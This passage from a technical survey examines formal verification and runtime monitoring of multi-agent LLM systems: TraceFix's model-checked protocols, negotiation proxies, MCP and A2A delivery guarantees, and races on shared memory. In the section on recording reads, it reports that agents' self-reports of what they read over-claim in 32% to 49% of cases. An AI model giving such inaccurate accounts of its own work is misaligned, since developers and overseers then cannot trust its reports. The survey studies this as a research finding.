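to the guard. It requires that the question be in the causal past of the tester's latest visible event. If the committer asks only once about each version, an old report can no longer satisfy the guard. Every failure that the tester recorded before it received the question is then visible to the committer when it decides.

Confirmation requires two messages per reviewer, or four for the tester and the security reviewer together. The extra monitor data is about 5 KB. The waiting time matters more, because a tester running a ten-minute test may not reply until it has finished. If the tester has crashed, the committer will wait forever unless it has a time limit, after which it must decide without an answer.

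Even then, the tester may find a regression just after it has replied, and the committer may merge before hearing about it. Asking again leaves the same gap after the second reply. To close the gap, the tester has to stop and wait. Cooper and Marzullo describe such a method for detecting that a condition *currently* holds. A process that is about to make the condition false first notifies the monitor, then blocks until the monitor releases it. In the merge example, the tester would have to notify the monitor and wait before changing its status to "failed". Cooper and Marzullo warn that these delays can alter the program's behaviour, especially if it uses timeouts. *Monitoring Distributed Systems Using Knowledge* (2011) also treats synchronisation between processes as a source of high overhead. Its method uses model checking in advance to find where local knowledge is insufficient, and adds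 as few synchronisations as possible.

Blocking ensures that the tester's status is "passed" when the merge happens, but it does not improve the patch. A regression that the tester is not yet allowed to record, or would have found a minute later, does the same damage as it would without blocking. How much confirmation is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the action can be undone. If a bad merge is easy to revert, the committer can act on the latest visible result, re-evaluate the guard whenever a new report arrives, and revert if the guard has become false. For a payment or deleting data, it is usually better to wait for the reply and do nothing if none arrives.

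## Experiments with conventional model checking of agent protocols

ZipperGen and its monitors have machine-checked proofs, but the experiments with them are small. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with TLC, a conventional model checker. They had a language model write coordination protocols for teams of agents, used TLC to search them for faults, and measured whether agents did better with the repaired versions. TLC checks specifications in TLA+, Lamport's language for describing a system by its sequences of global states.

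### From a task description to a checked protocol

TraceFix works as follows:

1. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads a description of the task and writes a "topology". This lists the agents, the resources they share (locks and counters), the first-in-first-out channels between them, and the labels that messages on each channel may carry.
2. The model writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation similar to pseudocode that a tool translates into TLA+. The programs contain only coordination, such as sending, receiving, and taking or releasing a lock.
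3. TLC explores every interleaving of these programs.
4. If TLC finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that leads there. The model edits the PlusCal programs and TLC checks them again.
5. Each agent receives its verified program as part of its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any coordination step that uses an undeclared channel, resource or label.

PlusCal represents agents' decisions as "either/or" branches. If a reviewer may approve a draft or ask for a revision, TLC explores both branches, even if the real agent would approve almost every time.

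TLC checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents never deadlock, that no agent finishes while still holding a lock, and that all channels are empty at the end. These properties make sense for almost any protocol, so nobody has to translate each task's requirements into a formula. However, a protocol can satisfy them without doing what the task requires.

### A 97-step counterexample

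In one task, seven agents produce a survey paper. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst supplies figures, a reviewer accepts sections or asks for revisions, and an editor assembles the paper. The protocol has six locks and 17 channels.

In the first version, the data analyst stopped after answering one request from each researcher. TLC found a sequence of 97 steps that ends in a deadlock. Its main events are these:

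1. The data analyst answers the four initial requests and stops.
2. The reviewer asks researcher D for a revision.
3. D sends the data analyst a new request, which nobody will ever read.
4. D waits for new figures, the reviewer waits for D's new draft, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

A test in which the reviewer accepts every first draft would not reveal this fault. The model repaired it by replacing the fixed count with a flag for each researcher. The data analyst now accepts requests in any order and stops only when all four researchers have finished. The reviewer had a similar fault because it counted approvals, and a second repair replaced that count with flags. TLC then explored all 7.7 million reachable states and found no violation.

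### How the search stays finite

A reviewer may ask for revisions forever, so executions can be arbitrarily long. The search still ends because TLC records the states it has visited and the model has a finite number of them. This number is finite because the number of agents is fixed, counters have limits, message labels come from a fixed list, and each channel can hold at most three messages by default.

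A channel limit can hide faults that occur only when more messages are waiting than the limit allows. Xia and colleagues avoid this by making the limit a requirement, so TLC reports a violation if any channel could hold a fourth message. A protocol that passes therefore has a universal channel bound of 3, at least in the model.

Xia and colleagues also checked five tasks with many channels, at channel limits of 3, 5 and 7 messages. Four passed at every limit, as expected if no channel ever holds more than three messages, since raising the limit then changes nothing. The fifth, a manufacturing task, timed out after 300 seconds at all three limits. They report that the final check of every task took less than 60 seconds, so the final check of this one presumably used a simpler model. They resolved several timeouts by lowering the channel limit or simplifying how agents retry failed steps in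 the model. The real agents kept the full retry behaviour, so they could still act in ways that TLC never explored.

### Results on 48 tasks

All 48 tasks in the benchmark eventually passed, 30 of them (62.5%) at the first attempt. The other 18 needed between one and four repairs each. Fourteen of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, but only 4 of the 16 hard ones did.

Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs. In seven of these, an agent committed to waiting on one channel before it knew where the next message would arrive. In six, an agent stopped while others could still send to it. The other nine repairs dealt with five timeouts, three syntax errors and one unread message. All nine tasks with locks but no messages passed at the first attempt, because the model reliably used the textbook method of taking locks in a fixed order. Newer models would probably need fewer repairs.

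The median check took less than a second and the longest took 57 seconds. Designing, checking and repairing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average, mostly for the language model.

### The cost of adding agents

These times apply to teams of three to seven agents. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that adding agents changes the complexity class of the problem. Checking one agent against a fixed formula in a standard temporal logic takes time polynomial in the size of its model. With several concurrent agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models, because the number of global states can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

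It is even harder to determine what a group of agents can achieve regardless of what the others do. Model checking is undecidable in the usual logic for such questions if agents remember everything they have observed but cannot observe each other's internal states. TraceFix avoids this difficulty by checking only whether a bad state is reachable.

The survey covers 38 studies, not including TraceFix. Only two of them verify multi-agent systems, and both represent the whole system as a single automaton. The survey therefore offers complexity theorems but no measurements of how cost grows with the number of agents. The state counts from TraceFix provide some:

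| Task family | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing shared code (locks only) | 525 | 33,000 | 2.1 million |
| Dining philosophers (locks only) | 336 | 17,000 | 867,000 |
| Survey paper (locks and messages) | 434 | 72,000 | 7.7 million |
| Database migration (locks and messages) | 122 | 1,100 | 12,000 |

In the first row, each additional agent multiplies the number of states by about eight. The check with seven agents took 57 seconds. If time grows in proportion to the number of states, ten agents would take about eight hours and twelve about three weeks. Partial-order reduction could help, since agents that edit different files are mostly independent. The database migration has far fewer states, even with 20 channels in its largest version, probably because its stages must happen in a fixed order.

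### Whether agents benefit from a verified protocol

Xia and colleagues then simulated all 48 tasks with four ways of coordinating the agents, two language models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per row. "Livelock" means that agents keep acting without making progress.

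| Coordination | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol in prompts, with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in prompts, without monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator controls all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The monitor had the largest effect on how many runs finished completely. The mediator prevented more deadlocks but could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so it often left objectives unfinished.

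With the weaker model, gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two conditions. Xia and colleagues present the smaller drop as a benefit of the verified protocol. But the agents without a monitor also had the protocol in their prompts, so the benefit seems to come from enforcing it.

A separate experiment isolated the effect of verification by comparing, for each of 15 tasks, a protocol that had failed TLC's check with one that had passed, using the same monitor for both. Deadlock or livelock fell from 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) to 19 (14.1%), and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. This is the best evidence that repairing a protocol from counterexamples improves what agents do. The improvement was clear for tasks where TLC had found a deadlock, but mixed for those where it had timed out.

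The link between a counterexample and behaviour in practice can be indirect. In one software task, the protocol that failed model checking could deadlock, with a developer holding the repository and waiting for the build server while a test runner held the build server and waited for the repository. None of the nine runs with this protocol deadlocked, but with two injected faults it met only 70.8% of objectives, compared with 100% for the repaired version.

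*DPBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that claim shared resources simultaneously, also suggests that protocols matter. It reports that deadlock depends on how many rounds of communication precede a claim, which strategy the prompt describes and how many agents take part. Within suitable ranges, every model tested coordinated successfully.

Using a team of agents is not always worthwhile. On the TraceFix tasks, a single agent took about 304 seconds per run, compared with 93 for a monitored team, but it cost $0.10 instead of $0.19 and needed no protocol.

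### Why failures remain after verification

TLC verifies the order of each agent's steps, but the monitor checks only whether each step is a permitted kind. Suppose the protocol tells two agents to take the repository lock before the build server lock. If one agent takes them in the opposite order, the monitor accepts both steps, and each agent may hold one lock while waiting for the other.

Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% of deadlocks and livelocks to such deviations, and propose giving each agent a counter that records which step comes next. This check would need only the agent's own history, so it would not require an order between independent events. *Concordat* (2026) describes a related approach that offers the model only the actions a finite-state protocol permits and keeps a monitor as a fallback.

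Enforcing the order of steps would probably not eliminate every failure. The mediator controlled all locks and messages, yet 4.5% of its runs ended in deadlock or livelock. TLC did not check for livelock, because a protocol may legitimately let a reviewer reject drafts forever. Tools can also fail in ways the model does not include, and strict enforcement can then make matters worse unless the protocol has a branch for the failure.

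### Checking messages in a negotiation

Some experiments check messages at run time without verifying a protocol in advance. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how agents delegate tasks and exchange messages, but it has no rules about which offers are legitimate in a negotiation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds such rules as invariants on messages. For example, each offer's turn number must be one higher than that of the previous message, and the deadline must never change. A proxy between the agents sends back any message that breaks a strict rule. It records but still forwards messages that merely look like mistakes, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one.

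In the main test, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total of 400 points, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300. Two models each completed 30 negotiations under three conditions. The last two columns cover only negotiations that ended in a recognised agreement.

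| Model | Condition | Agreement | Mean share of best total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and proxy | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
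| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and proxy | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts of Llama 3.1's three apparent failures and found that two were agreements their program had missed, so the model's true agreement rate was about 97%. With the fixed format alone, the agents agreed every time, so the proxy could not improve on that. The proxy mainly made results more consistent, an effect that is clear for Llama 3.1 but small enough to be chance for Llama 4 Scout. It barely changed the averages, and those of Llama 3.1 stayed close to the 75% that an even split achieves. Albayaydh and Zhao did not measure how much the proxy slowed the agents down.

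A second test used an auction in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy. With the proxy active, the right bidder won every time with both models. The winning bid was truthful in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1. Checks like the proxy's cannot detect untruthful bids, because the bidder's true value does not appear in any message.

The bargaining test cannot help to decide between partial orders and sequences, because each message answers the previous one and the sends and receives therefore have only one linearisation. The auction has independent events, and one of its rules forbids delivering a bid to a rival before the auction closes. If a bidder sent its bid directly to a rival, the verdict of a rule on sequences could depend on where the closing appeared in the log. A rule on the causal order would instead require the closing to be in the causal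 past of the delivery. Albayaydh and Zhao report no test of this kind.

### The comparison that is missing

TraceFix shows that exploring sequences of states works well for small teams, but it provides little evidence that requirements should refer to sequences. All linearisations of an execution end in the same global state, so they agree on whether it ends in a deadlock, with an unread message or with an unreleased lock. They also agree on mutual exclusion, since each lock orders the events of its successive holders. Stating all of these requirements on the causal order would therefore give the same verdicts.

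No published study appears to compare the two kinds of specification on the same agent tasks. Comparing TraceFix with ZipperGen as complete systems would not isolate the effect of the specification. ZipperGen prevents deadlocks by construction and adds control messages, so any difference in results could come from projection rather than from the kind of specification. ZipperGen's workflows also cannot directly express "accept whichever request arrives first", which the repaired data analyst needs. BSPL allows this, and *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* describes software for verifying BSPL protocols.

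A fair comparison would keep the agents, their messages and the method of enforcement the same, and vary only whether the specification describes linearisations or partial orders. It would need requirements on which the two kinds of specification can disagree. In the survey-paper task, the editor might be allowed to use a section only if the reviewer has approved its latest version. A researcher may have started another revision that the editor has not heard about, so "latest" can mean latest in the log or latest in the editor's causal past. Experimenters could express the first meaning in LTL or TLA+ and the second in PDL or Bollig's Causal Past Logic. To separate the effect of the specification from that of the search, they would also have to check both specifications with and without skipping interleavings.

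The most useful measurements would be:

- how often people and language models formalise a requirement correctly, judged on executions whose correct verdicts are known;
- how many planted faults each version misses, and how many false alarms it raises;
- how much time and memory the check before deployment takes;
- how often agents complete their tasks at run time, and how long they wait for information.

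Mistakes in formalisation could easily outweigh the other differences. In one test that Dantas and colleagues cite, translation from English into LTL was 44.4% accurate without help from users and 86.1% accurate with it. The test dates from 2023, so current models may do much better, but nobody knows whether causal formulas are easier or harder for them to produce correctly.

Such an experiment would need about 500 runs for each kind of specification to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deadlocks from 8.8% to 4.4%, or somewhat more because repeated runs of the same task resemble each other. At TraceFix's $0.19 per run, 1,000 runs would cost about $190.

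A first step that takes even less work would be to record the causal order of existing runs, generate several linearisations of each and give them all to the same sequence monitor. The choice of language matters if the monitor's verdict on requirements that teams actually use often changes between linearisations of the same run. If it almost never changes, teams can choose whichever language they find easier.

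## What deployed agent frameworks do to the assumptions

Most of the results so far assume a fixed set of agents with finitely many local states. They also assume that the agents influence each other only through messages, sent over known first-in-first-out channels that lose nothing and hold a limited number of messages. Two open protocols show how far these assumptions match current practice. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent, as the client, to servers that offer tools and data. A2A is the protocol from the negotiation experiments.

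### Agents and channels that appear during a run

Many systems create agents as they work. According to *CoAgent*, Claude Code runs teams of sub-agents in parallel, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. In A2A, agents publish "Agent Cards" that list their skills. The Agentic AI Foundation explains in its guide to A2A that a routing agent reads these skills when deciding whether to send work to an agent. The recipient may therefore be an agent that did not exist when the verification model was written.

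If the developer limits the number of agents, a model can include that many processes and leave most of them idle. This restores the assumption but makes the model much larger. A hundred agents have 9,900 possible channels and, even with only two local states each, about 10³⁰ combinations of states. The largest teams in the TraceFix experiment had seven agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is stricter about channels. Clients send requests and servers answer them, and according to the specification "no other message direction exists", so knowing the connections is enough to know the channels. A server that needs more information from a user has to return a result that asks for it, and the client then repeats its request with the answer.

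However, an MCP server need not be a single process. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, and the Model Context Protocol project says in its announcement that a server can now run behind a round-robin load balancer, which passes requests to several machines in turn. Two calls to "the same server" may then run on different machines, and nothing orders the events on one machine relative to those on the other. A modeller who draws the server as one line in an MSC adds an order that the system does not enforce, so a check could miss faults. Treating the handling of each request as a separate process is safer, but then the set of processes grows with every call.

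### Messages that overtake each other or disappear

The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a client to send every message as a separate HTTP request. The server replies with either a single object or a stream for that request, which carries progress notifications and then the final response. Messages within a stream are ordered, but concurrent requests can overtake each other, and so can their responses. The channel between client and server is therefore first-in-first-out only if the client waits for each response before sending the next request.

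A2A has a similar rule for streams. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* explains that several streams can be open at once and that all of them receive the same events in the same order. But the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also defines push notifications, which an agent sends as HTTP requests to a web address that the client supplies. HTTP does not order separate requests, so a notification that a task has finished could arrive before an earlier progress report.

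Delivery is not reliable either. Earlier versions of MCP let a client reconnect to an interrupted stream and collect what it had missed. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of this feature. A broken stream now loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again under a new ID. Suppose the request is a payment and the connection breaks after the server has charged the card but before the response arrives. The client sends the request again, and the server charges the card a second time. The server must treat the broken stream as a cancellation, but that does not undo the first charge.

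A model with reliable channels contains no such execution, so neither a check on sequences nor a check on partial orders would find the double payment. The documentation of KubeMQ, whose gateway carries A2A traffic, warns that dropped streams lose any undelivered events. It advises developers to make agents idempotent, so that processing the same request twice has the same effect as processing it once.

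Software around the agents can often restore the missing guarantees. It can number the messages between each pair of agents, hold back those that arrive early, resend those without an acknowledgement and discard duplicates. Projected programs like ZipperGen's could then run over an unreliable network. These measures don't help if the recipient has crashed permanently. A tool can also ignore a repeated payment request only if both requests carry the same payment number.

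### Queues and memory

MCP does not limit how many progress notifications a server may send before its final response. If the client is slow, any number of them may be waiting, so the channel has no universal bound. But if the client can read each notification as it arrives, the stream has an existential bound of 1, like the earlier producer and consumer. An existential bound is enough for requirements on the causal order, but not always for LTL requirements.

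A model with finite local states already has to simplify each agent's context, and MCP now raises the same issue for servers. A server that needs to remember something between calls gives the client a "handle", which the client passes back as an ordinary argument of a later call. Possible handles are unlimited, so the model has to replace them with a few categories, such as "valid" and "expired". If the simplified model still allows everything the real system can do, it may cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation of a safety requirement.

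| Assumption | In systems that use MCP or A2A | Effect on checking sequences | Effect on checking partial orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of agents | Holds only if the developer sets a limit | Each extra agent can multiply the number of states | MSO remains decidable only for some patterns of growth |
| Finite local states | Holds only after simplification | Possible false alarms | Possible false alarms |
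| Known channels | Holds in MCP once the connections are known; A2A agents can choose recipients during a run | The model must include every possible recipient | The model must include every possible recipient |
| Ordered, reliable delivery | Holds at most within one stream, until the connection breaks | Missed faults, or many more interleavings | Missed faults, or a larger class of MSCs |
| Bounded queues | No universal bound | The search may never end | An existential bound is often enough |
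| No influence except by message | Fails if agents share files or memory | No problem if the model includes the shared data | Missed dependencies unless reads and writes are events |

### Agents that share a memory

The last assumption in the table fails in a large share of practical systems. *CoAgent* describes sub-agents that read or write files, web pages and computer cluster configurations while other agents may be using them.

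Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested simultaneous updates on Letta, a framework in which several agents can share a block of memory. Four agents had to read a shared plan and append their next step to it at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. The six that survived match the number expected if the last writer in each round erased the other three additions.

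Suppose each of four agents reads the plan once and then writes back a longer version. These eight steps have 2,520 interleavings. All four additions survive in only 24 of them, those where each agent finishes before the next starts.

A causal order built only from messages cannot distinguish these cases. The agents send each other no messages, so all 2,520 interleavings are linearisations of the same MSC. A formula about the order of reads and writes gets the same verdict on all of them, whether or not any additions are lost. A conventional model checker that includes the plan among its variables would find the loss easily. For shared data, sequences of global states therefore have a clear advantage over a message-only causal order.

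### Adding reads and writes to the causal order

The simplest fix is to treat the shared memory as another process. Each read or write becomes a request to the memory, followed by its reply, and the memory handles requests one at a time. The earlier theorems about MSCs then apply again. But this also orders steps whose order makes no difference. If ten agents each read the same file once and nobody changes it, there are still more than three million different MSCs, one for each order of the reads.

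A more economical method adds only three kinds of edge for each shared item:

- from each write to every read that returns its value;
- from each write to the next write;
- from each read to the next write, which replaces the value that was read.

Two reads with no write between them remain independent. A check for lost updates needs the edges from writes to reads, from reads to writes, and from writes to writes. A monitor that checks what an agent could have known should follow only the edges from writes to reads, along with messages and each agent's own order. If agent B overwrites a file that agent A has read, A's read comes before B's write, but B has learned nothing about A.

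Recording reads is harder than recording writes. *S-Bus* (2026) describes software that sits between agents and their shared data and reconstructs what each agent has read. Its formal guarantees apply only to reads that it can observe. The agents' self-reports are not a good substitute because their over-claim rate in the paper is 32% as judged by a language model and 49% as judged by a human.

Developers can also avoid sharing. *CoAgent* describes systems that run one agent at a time, give each agent its own files to write, or give each agent a copy of the data and merge the copies at the end. With separate copies, agents cannot influence each other until the merge, which a model can represent as a single event. However, the merge may have to reconcile incompatible changes.

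### A lost to-do list and tools that finish out of order

LangGraph lets developers connect the steps of an agent system in a graph. It runs parallel steps in rounds, and all steps can access a shared state. By default, it stops with an error if two steps write to the same item in one round, but it lets a step in a later round overwrite an earlier result.

This default caused a fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. The to-do list that users saw while the agents were working vanished at the end of the run because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. Khan reproduced the fault with two to-do items, which disappeared under LangGraph's default rule but survived when the program used a rule that merged old and new values. In deer-flow itself, this repair conflicted with another component that had declared the same list with a different type.

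The harmful write comes after the earlier ones in every interleaving, so this fault is not a race. To reveal it, the model has to represent what each step writes. Exploring more orders or switching from sequences to partial orders would not reveal it.

Khan also found a fault that does depend on order. If a model requests several tool calls in one turn, ToolNode, LangGraph's standard component for executing them, starts them all at once, and each takes effect when it finishes. Khan gave models a task with five tools that create a database, set up its tables, load data, build a search index and finally allow live traffic.

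GPT-4o mini requested several calls at once in all 30 of its turns, and in 22 of them the calls took effect in the wrong order. Llama 3.2 requested several at once in 3 of 30 turns, and the order was wrong in 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one call at a time. In some runs, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Khan simulated the tools and how long they took, and no reordering occurred when all the tools took equally long. The experiment therefore shows that the fault is possible, but not how often it occurs in real systems.

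The problem was not visible in the conversation history. In all 33 turns with several calls, LangGraph listed the results in the order the model had requested them. A monitor that read this history as a sequence would report that the database existed before traffic was allowed.

A check on the causal order would correctly warn that calls can take effect out of order, even in a run where the tools happened to finish in the right order. If an agent sends five calls before it receives any response, their effects are independent of each other, so 120 orders are possible. When Khan made LangGraph wait for each result before starting the next call, all the reorderings disappeared, because each call then had the previous result in its causal past.

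### How often agents act on outdated information

Khan calls it "stale generation" when one agent reads an item, another agent changes it, and the first agent then commits a result based on the old value. For example, a flight-booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it is composing the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the flight for 14 June.

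Khan measured how often this happened in 100 sessions with GPT-4o on each of three workloads:

| Workload | How the agents use shared data | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | The executor reads the plan after the planner has written it | 1% |
| Triage | A reporter, a triager and an engineer work in a pipeline, and their reads can overlap | 35% |
| Edit and review | Both agents read the document before either writes | 100% |

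The design of the first and last workloads practically determined their results. The 35% for triage is more informative because it depended on when the model called its tools. But Khan describes all three rates as products of the workload design, so none of them is an estimate of how common the problem is in practice.

Two further tests suggest that the architecture matters most. In six scenarios based on published LangGraph and AutoGen examples, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 sessions without one. Khan also searched a public collection of 1,242 agent traces. The 600 that Khan's software could convert contained no stale generation, but few of them had agents that read and then wrote shared data. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) notes that current benchmarks report overall success rates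 and cannot separate concurrency failures from a lack of ability. This may be one reason better estimates are hard to find.

An outdated value only sometimes changes what an agent does. Khan took cases from the experiments and asked the same agents again with the newer value. The reviewer reached a different decision in all 43 cases, the engineer in 18 of 33 and the editor in none of 100. The reviewer's task was to assess the document, whereas the editor wrote a definition that did not depend on the document.

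Prevention is easier with a shared memory than in the earlier example, where a merge happened while a failure report was in transit. All writes pass through the memory, so it can reject a commit if anything the agent read has changed. Khan found that each rejection requires roughly one additional generation. On one workload, this method used about 8% more tokens than no protection. On the others, the difference was too small to detect or the data were inconclusive.

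It reduced stale generation to zero in two workloads, but 3% remained in triage. In those sessions, the triager read an old version of a ticket and passed the work on without writing anything, so the memory had no commit to reject. The fault runs from the old ticket to the triager's read, then through a message to the engineer, so a causal order must include both memory events and messages to capture it.

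### Charts with a growing set of processes

Theorists have relaxed several of these assumptions. Leucker and colleagues use a grammar to describe executions with any number of processes. Its rules can place one chart after another, or split the current processes into two teams that continue separately with new processes and later rejoin. Only a fixed number k of processes have names at any moment, and only named processes can take part in the next step.

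In one example, a car drives past any number of transmitters, each handing the connection to the next. Three names are enough: one for the car, one for the current transmitter and one for the next. Model checking remains decidable for monadic second-order logic (MSO), even when formulas can also quantify over processes.

The limit on names excludes some common patterns. If an orchestrator can start any number of workers and reads their replies in the order it started them, no fixed k is enough. Reading the replies in reverse order stays within the limit, however many workers there are, because each worker's exchange then encloses the next one's.

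If the replies can arrive in any order, no other grammar can solve the problem either. Suppose the orchestrator starts n² workers, arranged row by row in a square, and their replies arrive column by column. Consecutive sends link the workers in each row, and consecutive receives link those in each column, so the execution encodes an n × n grid and the tree-width has no limit. By Gastin and Aiswarya's general theorem on tree-width, MSO is undecidable for this pattern. Exploring global states does not avoid the difficulty, because an unlimited number of workers also has infinitely many states. Both methods become possible again if the number of workers is limited.

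### Charts with lost messages and other delivery rules

In *Extending Compositional Message Sequence Graphs*, Bollig, Leucker and Lucas allow messages to be lost or to arrive without a recorded send, for instance because they are left over from an earlier session. A send with no receive in its own chart has a number and can match a receive with the same number in a later chart. If the sender reuses that number for another such send before the match, the earlier message counts as lost. Their main example is a version of the alternating bit protocol.

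Checking MSO formulas on these graphs is decidable and doesn't require the safety condition that the earlier graphs with incomplete charts needed. Every path counts as an execution, and an unmatched message is lost. The method still assumes a fixed set of processes, and the supply of numbers limits how many messages can be in transit and still arrive.

Modelling an MCP client that repeats a lost request also requires a delivery rule that lets the repeated request arrive. In the model of first-in-first-out channels by Di Giusto and colleagues, a message that never arrives blocks all later messages from the same sender to the same recipient, so the retry cannot succeed. It can succeed in their fully asynchronous model, where messages can overtake each other and a lost message does not block later ones.

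Di Giusto and colleagues proved that their models form a hierarchy. Every execution with mailboxes is also possible with causal delivery, every execution with causal delivery is possible with first-in-first-out channels, and every execution with these channels is possible in the fully asynchronous model. A proof that a bad event never happens in the fully asynchronous model therefore also covers the stricter delivery rules. Deadlocks are an exception because a stricter rule can cause one, as when an early result blocked the critique in the orchestrator's mailbox.

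The more permissive model can cost much more to check, as it did for the replicated log that Enea and colleagues tested.

### Whether traces contain the causal order

Reconstructing the causal order of a run requires a trace that identifies which agent performed each event, where the event comes in that agent's sequence, and which send belongs to each receive. If agents share data, the trace must also identify the version that each read returned and each write replaced.

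The July 2026 revision of MCP documents how requests can carry trace information in OpenTelemetry format, a common standard for monitoring software. The "traceparent" field identifies the whole trace and the operation that made the call. If both sides use it and record when their operations start and end, a call yields four events in a known order: the client sends the request, the server receives it, the server responds and the client receives the response. Combined with each agent's own order of events, this is enough for ordinary calls. It does not show that two agents used the same file, or that a request with a new ID repeats one that was lost.

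*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that neither protocol had built-in tracing or an identifier for an entire collaboration between agents. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists "Timestamp" and "Traceability" among four official example extensions for A2A, so an agent can comply with A2A without recording either.

Individual products add their own data. In Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, for instance, message metadata can include the publication time in milliseconds, the name of the delegating agent and the depth of the chain of calls. If a planner delegates tasks to workers X and Y, both messages have the same delegating agent and depth. The timestamps show when the planner published them, but not whether X received its task before or after some other message.

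Existing standards can record the causal order of calls if every participant chooses to use them, but they generally can't record dependencies through shared data. For messages, they lack only a counter for each agent and an identifier for each message. Reads of shared data are harder to record, because an agent with command-line access can open a file without notifying any tracing software.

### Do language models have enough structure to verify?

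Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, raise a more basic objection. Older kinds of agent had explicit beliefs, intentions or transition rules that a verifier could analyse, but a language model has none. It may contradict itself or invent facts, and even if it has followed a protocol so far, nothing guarantees that it will follow it in the next turn.

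They propose to verify the dialogue instead. A verification agent queries the model, or observes its conversation with a person, and translates each assertion into a logical rule. It then combines these rules with the rules of the dialogue and the properties the model should satisfy. A contradiction indicates a problem. For example, verification fails if the model asserts that p implies q and that q implies r, but the specification forbids r from following from p.

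The translated assertions form a set, so all linearisations of a conversation yield the same result. This avoids the choice between sequences and partial orders, but it discards the order in which the assertions were made. If a model corrects an earlier mistake, the set contains both the mistake and the correction, and the model may appear inconsistent although its latest answer is right.

The objection is sound for the content of a model's answers, but ZipperGen's proofs verify coordination without predicting that content. Khan's theorems about detecting and preventing faults also don't require a model to give the same answer twice, because they apply to recorded histories in which the written values can be anything. Predictability matters only for the further claim that an agent would have decided differently with newer data, which Khan tested by asking the agents again.

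This reply depends on software that controls what the agents can do. In the TraceFix experiment, deadlocks and livelocks were much more common when agents only had a verified protocol in their prompts than when a monitor also restricted their steps. Dialogue verification could help establish whether a message labelled "approved" expresses a real approval, but it needs a reliable translation from natural language into logic, which Nieves and colleagues list as an open problem.
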